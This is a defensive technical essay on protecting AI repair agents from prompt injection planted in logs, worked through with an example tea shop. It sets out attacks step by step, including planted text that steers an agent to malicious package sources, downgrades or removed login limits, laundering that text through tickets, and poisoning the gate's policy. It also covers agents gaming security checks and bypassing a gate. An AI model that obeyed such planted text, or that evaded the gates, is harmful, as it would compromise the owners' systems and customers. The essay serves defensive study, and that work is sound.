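The agent could request a check from a fresh process that has never read the log. Suppose the owner allows eight fixed checks, one of which compares the database version with the file. An attacker might influence which check runs, but not its result. A choice among eight options carries only log₂ 8 = 3 bits, far too little to specify a repository.

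### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the plan from the untrusted data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes it as isolating control flow, the order of the agent's steps, from data flow, the movement of values between those steps.

It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains. The pattern divides work between a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model, which reads that data but has no tools. Suppose the tea shop's owner asks an assistant to copy a delivery date from a supplier's email into the calendar. The privileged model plans the steps, and the quarantined model reads the email and returns the date. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step such as sending the customer list to a stranger.

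The email can still contain a false date, and a repair can go wrong in the same way. If the plan is to find the recommended package source and install from it, the attacker only has to supply that source and can leave the plan unchanged. Preventing this requires a policy on the values, such as a rule that package sources must come from the owner's file. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that CaMeL performs no checks on data flow when it runs without policies.

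This design is hard to use for diagnosis because each finding affects what to do next. The tea shop's agent consulted the release notes because it had read about a missing function in the log. A planner that could not read the log would have had to prepare for that possibility, and every other one, in advance. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defences based on policies or expected behaviour, including CaMeL, do not generalise easily to incident response, but they did not test CaMeL on incidents.

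One intermediate design is the original dual-LLM pattern, which, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, lets the planner see restricted outputs from the quarantined model. For example, the quarantined model could classify an error as one of eight known kinds. This should work for familiar faults, but new faults may not fit any of the categories, and those are the faults for which an owner most needs a flexible agent.

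*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on the task-relevant content of untrusted data, so adding irrelevant material should not change it. An agent could meet this condition and still be led into malicious remediation, because a false claim about what caused the fault is relevant to the task.

### Removing outsiders' text from telemetry

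Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to defend against their own telemetry attack. It lets the agent read the logs but removes what outsiders wrote in them. They argue that this is practical in IT operations because an application produces a limited set of telemetry formats, most of them have a regular structure, and outsiders' text rarely helps with a diagnosis.

Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield finds where outsiders' text can appear. It runs the same crawler and fuzzer as the attack, but sends a unique test string, called a canary, instead of a malicious message. The owner can add parts of the application that the crawler missed. AIOpsShield then collects all logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary, including versions that are capitalised differently or use a common encoding.

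Next, AIOpsShield derives a template for each kind of entry that contains the canary. For strictly structured data, a program can do this directly. For looser log lines, a language model writes a regular expression, a pattern that picks out the variable parts. To keep the pattern from depending on the canary's wording, AIOpsShield gives the model five versions of the entry with different random strings. It then tests the expression and returns any errors to the model to fix. The model also labels each variable part, for example as "username", and AIOpsShield marks the parts that contained the canary as untrusted.

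At run time, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry on its way to the agent and replaces each untrusted value with its label and a number. For example, a username containing repair advice becomes "User#12". The same value always gets the same number, so the agent can still see that one visitor caused 40 errors. The original logs remain intact for human investigators.

The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When Pasquini and colleagues reran their attacks, none succeeded, because AIOpsShield removed every planted message before the agent could read it.

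To test whether the missing text made the agent perform worse, they compared the Flash agent's 36 attack-free runs on real faults with 36 more that used AIOpsShield. The table groups the results by task type.

| Task | Successes without AIOpsShield | Successes with AIOpsShield |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Locating it | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Analysing its cause | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
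| Repairing it | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

One extra failure in 36 runs could easily be chance. But the test could not have detected harm to root cause analysis, because the agent always failed at that anyway. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a misconfigured port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a visitor types. If the tea shop's payment page crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, AIOpsShield would hide the character that explains the crash.

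*Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes a milder approach that keeps outsiders' text but limits its length, marks where it begins and ends, and tells the model to treat it as data. This would preserve the apostrophe, but it relies on the model following the instruction. The paper's prototype groups events using only provider-generated fields and does not implement the rest of the proposal.

### Gaps in coverage

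AIOpsShield protects only the fields that its setup finds. An entry that matches no template reaches the agent unchanged, so one missed field could let an attack through. Suppose each of AstronomyShop's 132 templates had an independent 1% chance of being missing. The chance of at least one gap would be

1 − 0.99^132 ≈ 73%

The 1% figure is hypothetical, and an attacker would still have to find the gap. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the owner has the advantage because the owner can read the source code, while an outsider usually cannot. This advantage is smaller if the application is open source. It also depends on keeping the templates up to date, since a new release of the application may log visitors' text in new places.

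The rerun was an easy test of coverage because the setup used the attack's own crawler and fuzzer, so it was likely to find the same fields the attack would use. The result is strong evidence that replacing the text works once AIOpsShield has found the field, but much weaker evidence that the setup would find every field available to an attacker with different tools. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that some telemetry may have no structure for a template to capture, and recommend checking the generated patterns by hand.

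The rerun also did not include an attacker who knew about AIOpsShield and searched for gaps. *HunterAgent* (2026) reports such a test on another system, which reconstructs intrusions from telemetry. The attacker knew how the system worked and added forged network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily total. Precision, the share of the system's findings that were correct, fell by 8.7 percentage points. Comparing the records with other types of telemetry limited the damage. HunterAgent doesn't replace outsiders' text with labels, so this result doesn't indicate how AIOpsShield would perform.

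### What valid provenance can miss

Someone authorised to write the desired state can be wrong, dishonest or compromised. The attackers who put a backdoor in XZ Utils had write access to the project, so an attestation linking the software to the project's repository would have been accurate. SLSA's levels do not specify what a project should contain, and a draft of its Source Track lets the organisation that controls a repository decide what its software is intended to do.

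A record can also be genuine and current but still wrong. When Flux reopened the tea shop's port during the data theft, it was enforcing the newest approved version of the file. The file would have passed a freshness check because nobody had yet recorded the engineer's decision to close the port.

The hardest case is laundering, in which an agent turns untrusted text into a record under its own name. At the tea shop, it could happen in four steps:

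1. A visitor's text in the web log blames a faulty database build and recommends another.
2. The agent summarises this in a ticket, as its own diagnosis.
3. A second agent treats the ticket as an internal record, drafts a change to the configuration and signs the commit.
4. Argo CD verifies the signature and applies the change.

Every provenance check gives a correct result, because the first agent did write the ticket and the second did sign the commit. But nothing records that a visitor's text shaped both. In Tenet's similar Ghostjacking attack, one agent repeated a forged resolution as its own finding, and another agent trusted it.

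Laundered text can re-enter the repair loop in many ways. Bilal and colleagues point out that AIOps depends heavily on tickets, runbooks, on-call notes, incident reviews and chat transcripts, all of which an agent might help write. They recommend that benchmarks include incorrect tickets and outdated runbooks, which would help measure how readily agents accept them.

An owner can block the last step by leaving the agents' keys off Argo CD's trusted list for the production repository, so that a person has to sign each change. But that person will probably start from the ticket, which doesn't show that its diagnosis came from a stranger.

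### Carrying labels through each step

A better answer to laundering is to attach source labels to every input and copy them to everything derived from it. If *L*(*x*) is the set of sources behind *x*, then an output *y* that a model produces from *n* inputs gets

*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*_*n*)

The tea shop's ticket would then list "website visitor" among its sources, and so would the commit. A program could apply the least-trusted-input rule to this list before accepting the signature.

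The labels have to outlast a single run. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, so a ticket could start the next run without its label. MemLineage attaches the label to the memory entry, so it survives from one session to the next. A company would have to do the same for tickets, runbooks and commits, which are usually stored in separate products.

A system can easily lose labels when it rewrites its notes. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the source's limits on how to use it. The paper cites a study that found this in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that the collapse had caused.

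The software around the model should attach the labels, because an attacker can write a false label into the text. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, one planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool's output to the call that requested it fixed this weakness.

It is also hard to know which inputs influenced a model's output. Matching exact words would miss a diagnosis that the agent has paraphrased. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which also looks for similar meaning, causal influence on decisions and persistence through memory. On 400 test scenarios, it was substantially better than FIDES at detecting untrusted data that reached a sensitive action. NeuroTaint examines records after a run has finished, so it can help an investigator find a laundered ticket but cannot stop the repair.

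Labels add little computing overhead. Shah and Kathrotia built software that records each movement of information within an agent system. Its basic checks typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, and a record averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand records needs about half a megabyte. Checks that call another model require more computation, and planted text can mislead that model too.

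Shah and Kathrotia tested the records on 240 runs, half of which contained deliberate faults. With full records, the system detected 98.3% of the faults and raised no false alarms. With only a log of tool calls, it detected 16.7%. The researchers designed both the records and the faults, so detection would probably be lower for attacks they did not anticipate. The records of which inputs led to which outputs were especially valuable. Without them, the system traced 48.3% of the faults to the right step, down from 98.3%.

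The larger problem is that the "untrusted" label spreads. If an agent bases each conclusion on 20 inputs, and each input has an independent 5% chance of containing outsiders' text, about 64% of its conclusions will be labeled untrusted. Those conclusions then go into tickets and runbooks, and later repairs that draw on them get the same label, so the agent may eventually need approval for nearly everything.

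Shah and Kathrotia suggest ways to slow this down, such as summarising trusted and untrusted material separately or tracking the sources of each claim. Separate summaries would let the tea shop's agent rely on the job history even after reading the web log. Tracking the sources of each claim is more precise but requires more records, and a mistake could remove a label that is still needed.

An owner also needs a way to restore trust in a conclusion. A person could check it against independent evidence and then sign it, as a seal commit does for unsigned history. Signing without checking removes the warning label and puts a human signature on the visitor's advice.

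## Limiting what any fix may do

Provenance checks can fail when a trusted person makes a mistake or an agent repeats a stranger's text under its own name. An owner can prepare for this by limiting what any fix may do, whether or not the agent's diagnosis is correct. For example, the tea shop's agent has a capability that lets it install software only from the database maker's repository.

### Separating proposals from changes

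In a propose-commit split, the model drafts changes, and a separate gate outside its control decides whether to apply them. Bilal and colleagues sort an agent's tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. The model may query logs and draft a new configuration, but any call that alters the system has to pass the gate. In the notation used earlier, where *a*(*s*) is the state that change *a* would produce from state *s*, their gate allows the change only if

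Policy(*a*) ∧ Invariants(*a*(*s*)) ∧ Integrity(evidence)

The policy covers who may change what. Invariants are conditions that must hold after every change, whatever the reason given for it. The last term checks the origin and consistency of the agent's evidence. A planted log entry might pass that check, but the policy and invariants do not depend on the diagnosis.

The gate has to be outside the model because text that misleads the model can also mislead it about its rules. Many owners write security rules into an agent's instruction files and rely on the model to follow them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the surrounding software. They recommend keeping approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot modify. The gate must also be the only route to the system, because an agent that holds the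 server's administrator password can bypass it.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) tested this design on a four-machine Kubernetes cluster. The planner can be an ordinary program or a language model, but it can only propose one of four kinds of action and a target. A fixed program then checks the proposal against limits on resources and disruption, asks for approval where the policy requires it, and saves the earlier state so it can undo the change. In ten runs with a faulty software release, ARBITER chose to roll back the release every time. Kubernetes's standard autoscaler either added more copies of the faulty release or did nothing.

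A short list of actions can be enough for some useful repairs. But one of ARBITER's four actions is a rollback, and an attacker who makes a healthy release look faulty could use it to bring back an older, vulnerable one. As Bilal and colleagues point out, even a gate that works perfectly guarantees only the properties it has been set up to check.

### A closed list of actions

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) applies a closed list of actions to security incidents. The model reads alerts and chooses among six actions: block a network address, end a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. It supplies the action's name and a target, but never writes a command. A management program checks the target's format, inserts it into a command template, and rejects the resulting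 command if it calls a program not on an approved list or contains characters that could start a second command.

The researchers simulated three attacks, which produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 of these, it correctly proposed blocking the address of an attacker who was guessing passwords. Once it proposed ending a malicious process but named the wrong target, in a format the program would have rejected. When the attacker misused a valid account, the model four times proposed blocking the attacker's address but never proposed disabling the account.

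The system was in manual mode, so none of the 41 actions ran. The test shows what the model proposed and how the checks would have handled it, but not how the system performs when it acts alone. Each proposal took between 19 and 58 seconds.

A format check also can't detect a wrong target that is correctly formatted. If planted text led the model to block the address of the tea shop's payment provider, the address would pass the check and the shop would stop taking payments. The closed list prevents the attacker from running arbitrary commands, but it still allows harmful choices among the permitted ones.

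Koutidis and colleagues put a separate filter in front of the model. The filter raised detection of 200 hostile inputs from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. However, the median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The hostile inputs came from public collections of prompts written to make models misbehave, so the result is weak evidence about how well the filter would catch plausible false fixes.

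The main drawback of a closed list is that it rules out some useful repairs. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that patching and restoring old configurations would need a longer list or human approval. The tea shop's legitimate upgrade is not among their six actions, just as the firewall rule in Takayama's trial was not on AWS's list. The shop could add "install a current release from the database maker", with the repository fixed in the template. Adding "run a command" or "change a setting" would allow most of what the list had ruled out.

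### Assuming the attacker already steers the agent

Podala Narasimha's architecture for agents on Kubernetes has seven layers, which limit what an attacker gains by controlling the agent.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Identity | Gives each agent its own account, with short-lived credentials |
| Authorisation and admission | Makes the cluster itself reject forbidden changes |
| Execution isolation | Runs scripts the agent writes in a disposable sandbox without credentials |
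| Network | Lets the agent reach only the model, a gateway and the service that looks up addresses |
| Tool mediation | Makes the gateway check each tool call, including its arguments |
| Data and secrets | Keeps passwords in the tool servers, where the agent never sees them |
| Runtime detection | Watches for unusual behaviour and provides a rehearsed way to disable the agent |

Governance rules apply across all seven. In production, the agent can read data and propose changes on its own, but a person must approve each direct change, and the cluster blocks deletions.

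In one of the paper's examples, an attacker uses a log line to tell the agent to shut down a shop's checkout by reducing its number of copies to zero. If the agent tries, the gateway rejects the request because the number is zero. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster's admission policy is supposed to reject the same request. The two checks run in different places, so one mistake should not disable both.

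The admission policy in the paper's sample code applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. In the reference design, however, the agent cannot reach the cluster directly, and a tool server in another section makes the change under its own account. The paper's text says the policy should cover both kinds of account, but an operator who copied the sample unchanged would lose the second check on changes made through the tool server.

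The architecture is a reasoned design whose effectiveness has not yet been tested. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments that would disable the layers one at a time. The paper also lists the risks that would remain, including harmful actions that comply with every policy and proposals whose harm is too subtle for a reviewer to notice.

### Three invariants and a fix that passes them

In the telemetry experiments, the attacker aimed for one of three fixes: a malicious package source, a downgrade or a weaker configuration. Suppose the tea shop's gate enforces three invariants. Software must come from an approved source, the database must be version 8.0 or later, and all connections must be encrypted.

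| Proposed fix | Approved source | Minimum version | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install "version 8.0" from the attacker's repository | **Blocks** | Passes | Passes |
| Return to version 7.4 from the maker's repository | Passes | **Blocks** | Passes |
| Switch health checks to unencrypted connections | Passes | Passes | **Blocks** |
| Remove the limit on failed logins | Passes | Passes | Passes |

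Each of the first three fixes fails exactly one check, so the shop needs all three invariants. The gate only has to compare the proposed state with a short list, without detecting the planted text or judging the diagnosis.

These restrictions do not block the fourth fix. Suppose the shop locks an account after five wrong passwords. An attacker locks several accounts on purpose and plants a message in the username field claiming that the login limit is faulty and is shutting out real customers. The agent finds the locked accounts, accepts the explanation and removes the limit. This fix changes no software and leaves every connection encrypted, but it lets the attacker guess staff passwords indefinitely.

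If the owner adds a fourth invariant, the attacker can still look for a fifth fix, because invariants permit everything that nobody thought to forbid. A closed action list blocks any action that isn't on it. Using both makes sense because the list would keep the agent away from the login settings, and the invariants would catch a permitted action with a harmful result, such as a rollback to version 7.4.

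The gate also has to consider what happens during a repair. An agent might turn off encryption, restart the database and turn encryption on again, and a check of the final state would find nothing wrong. Bilal and colleagues state the stricter condition for network changes: if *s*_*t* is the state at time *t* and the change takes until time *T*, then

Invariants(*s*_*t*) must hold for every *t* from 0 to *T*

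An attacker who can intercept the shop's traffic may need only the minute in between.

### Should an automatic fix ever weaken security?

A broader rule would forbid an automatic fix from making security worse in any respect the owner can test. Let *C*(*s*) be the set of security checks that state *s* passes. The gate allows a change only if

*C*(*s*) ⊆ *C*(*a*(*s*))

so every check that passed before must still pass afterwards. With a check for login limits, this rule would block the fourth fix. It would also have stopped Flux from reopening the port that an engineer had closed during the data theft. The owner doesn't have to invent the checks, because organisations such as the Center for Internet Security publish long lists of them.

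Repairs made in good faith would sometimes break the rule. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, that wrote cloud configurations and then revised them up to five times in response to error messages. No attacker was involved. The study tracked 30 security checks through 4,440 revisions, looking for any that passed before a revision and failed after it.

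The share of revisions that broke a check depended heavily on how a broken check was defined. A configuration can contain several storage buckets, and the same check applies to each one. The inclusive definition counts a check as broken if any bucket passed it before the revision and any bucket fails it afterwards, which happened in 24.8% of revisions. But it also counts a configuration in which one bucket passed and another failed all along. The strict definition requires every bucket to pass before and every bucket to fail afterwards, which happened in 5.2% of revisions. It misses a revision that exposes only one of two buckets.

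A gate could avoid both errors by checking each bucket separately, but it would have to match each old bucket to its new counterpart. That can be difficult, because 79% of the revisions that broke a check under the inclusive definition had also restructured the configuration. Agyekum and Santos also found that 36.6% of the checks broken under that definition passed again after an average of 1.2 further revisions, so it makes sense to let the agent finish its draft before applying the rule.

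If the tea shop's agent made 20 repairs a week and broke checks at these rates, the rule would block one to five of them. The real number could be quite different, because the study measured older models drafting configurations, not repairing live systems.

The no-weakening rule also encourages an agent to satisfy the checks without making the system safer. Agyekum and Santos cite an earlier study of ordinary program code in which using a security scanner as a gate increased hidden degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. The rule protects only against problems its checks can detect, and repeated attempts to pass those checks can shift problems to areas they don't cover.

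### An exception path

Some legitimate repairs have to weaken security. Suppose a shop updates its database to version 8.1, which closes a security hole but loses one order in fifty. Going back to 8.0 would stop the losses but reopen the hole. If the gate blocked every repair that weakened security, the shop would keep losing orders until the vendor released a fix, and the owner would probably switch the gate off.

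An exception could work as follows:

1. The agent submits the exact change, the check that will fail and a date on which the exception ends.
2. A separate program places the same test orders on isolated copies running 8.0 and 8.1. It doesn't read the web log or the agent's diagnosis.
3. A person compares the results with the maker's own notices and approves or refuses the change.
4. The gate applies the approved change and alerts the owner if the weakness is still there on the end date.

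In Podala Narasimha's design, an approval covers only one tool call with specific arguments, and it expires. An agent that obtains approval to install version 8.0 can't use it to install version 7.4. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer the proposed change, the completed checks, the rollout plan, the conditions for undoing the change and links to the evidence.

The independent test matters because the attacker will target the exception path. If the attacker plants a false claim that 8.1 loses orders, the test disproves it when all the test orders arrive. A real fault works better for the attacker, such as an unusual order that crashes 8.1 but not 8.0. The test then confirms the fault, and the person has to decide whether one unusual order justifies reopening a security hole, when blocking that kind of order might be the better repair.

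### Buying time

A harmful fix will sometimes pass the gate, so an owner also needs ways to limit how far it spreads and how long it lasts. These measures all delay legitimate repairs or leave some of them to people. The times below are invented for an example tea shop that has grown to ten web servers.

| Measure | What it limits | Cost in repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on an isolated copy | Harm that appears during the trial | 20 minutes before any server is repaired |
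| Staged rollout to one server, then three, then six, with 30-minute waits | The number of servers a bad fix reaches before someone notices | 45 minutes per server on average, and an hour for the last six |
| Automatic rollback | How long a detected fault lasts | Little for a good fix, unless a false alarm undoes it |
| Suspension during a declared incident | Automatic changes that interfere with the response | 40 minutes per ordinary fault, if an engineer takes 45 minutes and the agent takes five |

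Shahriar and colleagues describe a workflow for cloud security fixes that explores a replica of the production system, then applies only the verified steps to production. A staged rollout instead tests the fix on the first server, which real customers are using.

Both methods usually check for errors and slow responses, but a poisoned fix may cause neither, especially if it installs a hidden program that stays inactive for a day. The tests should therefore also check for new software sources, unexpected network connections and security checks that no longer pass. Even then, staged rollout mainly gives people time to notice a problem on one server before it reaches ten.

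*Cordon* (2026) reports rolling back an agent's file changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds over 15 trials. Effects outside the files are harder to undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires an inverse for every operation that might need undoing, but acknowledges that some operations have none. For example, if an attacker has copied customer records, restoring the server doesn't remove the attacker's copy. *Mnemosyne* (2026) reduces this problem by holding an agent's external actions in an outbox until the gate has approved and recorded them.

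A rollback can also create a weakness. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that a rollback may restore a permission that someone deliberately revoked after the saved point. Only 27 of the 435 works in that survey offer any rollback mechanism, so researchers have little evidence on how often this happens. The gate should check a rollback like any other change.

Suspending the agent during an incident prevents it from reversing an engineer's emergency work, but an attacker might declare a false incident to keep it from repairing real damage. Only staff should be able to declare an incident, and the suspension should cover only the affected servers and end at a set time unless someone renews it. Podala Narasimha's architecture also includes an automatic suspension, a circuit breaker that stops the agent after repeated failed repairs or policy refusals and hands the incident to a person.

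### The order of recovery

Suppose these limits fail and the tea shop's owner finds the attacker's database on the server. The false repository is also listed in the nightly maintenance job, a ticket and the agent's memory. The owner should recover in four steps.

The owner should stop the loop, including the agent, the maintenance job and any controller that enforces the affected files. Podala Narasimha recommends shutting down the agent and also revoking its identity, so that a surviving copy can't act. The owner should also disconnect the compromised server so that the attacker can't keep using it during the next step.

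**Correct the poisoned source.** The owner removes the repository from the maintenance job, and then has to find every conclusion that depended on the false claim. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) gives a precise condition. If *p* is the false premise and *J*(*b*) is everything that conclusion *b* rests on, directly or indirectly, then each conclusion the agent keeps must satisfy

*p* ∉ *J*(*b*)

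The agent must discard a conclusion that fails this test, unless it can derive the conclusion again from independent evidence that excludes *p*. It would discard the ticket that identifies the old database build as the cause. It could keep the conclusion that the server runs version 8.0 if a fresh reading confirmed it. This method requires a record of what each conclusion is based on, which many systems don't keep.

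To repair the system, the owner rebuilds the server from a trusted image, installs the maker's release, and replaces any passwords the attacker could have read.

**The agent should restart its loop in a new session.** Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a rollback removed text from the prompt but the model server kept its internal working data for that text. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the data from the remaining text corrected all 25.

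Making the repairs in a different order can bring the weakness back. If the owner repairs the server while the loop is running, the maintenance job reinstalls the attacker's database that night. If the owner corrects the job first but leaves the agent running, the agent can write the false repository back into the job as part of an investigation already in progress.

Repairing the server before correcting the source is risky even with the loop stopped. Engineers use the same runbooks, images and maintenance jobs as the agent, so they could reinstall the attacker's software themselves. Someone might also see a healthy server and restart the loop too early.

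Restarting before the repair is risky for an agent that infers its desired state. It could read the attacker's repository from the running server, treat it as normal and save that conclusion to its cleaned memory. A fixed-rule controller wouldn't make this mistake, but it would restore only what its file covers, and the three lines in the tea shop's file don't cover hidden programs.

### Who protects the policy?

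The gate's policy is itself a description of how the system should be, so an attacker can try to poison it. If the attacker added one repository to the approved list, the original attack would pass every check. A second policy could protect the first, but it would need protection too.

An owner can't remove this regress but can end it at a policy that is much easier to protect than the rest of the system. Suppose the tea shop changes its configuration 2,000 times a year and its policy four times, and has 100 hours a year for review. That allows three minutes per change if the shop reviews only the configuration changes, or 25 hours per change if it reviews only the policy changes. Few people need permission to edit a policy that rarely changes, and an unexpected edit stands out. The owner can require two people to sign each edit and leave the agent's key off the list of accepted keys.

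*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) keeps its invariants few so that a person, and where possible a program, can determine whether a change preserves them. Keeping the list short conflicts to some extent with layered defence. Podala Narasimha warns that seven layers produce many policies in different tools, and that operators must test whether those policies agree. One compromise is to treat a short list of invariants as the authority and test every layer against it. *SoK* (2026) recommends treating each policy update as a production change, with a risk assessment, a gradual rollout and monitoring.

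A policy that changes slowly can become outdated. If someone discovers a serious flaw in version 8.0, the shop's minimum version should rise before the next quarterly review. Under the rule in *Falsifiable Release Gates*, the system may tighten its own policy without asking, but a person must merge any change that loosens it. An agent that reads about the flaw could then raise the minimum to 8.1 immediately, but an agent misled by a planted message could not lower it to 7.4.

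A stricter rule is not always safer, though. An attacker who has put malicious code into release 8.3 would want the minimum version set to 8.3, because the gate would then reject every clean release. An attacker who only wants an outage could get the agent to remove the maker's repository from the approved list, which would also cut off security updates. The agent could safely be allowed to refuse a suspicious new release for a day, but a person should approve any rule that forces the shop to install a new release.
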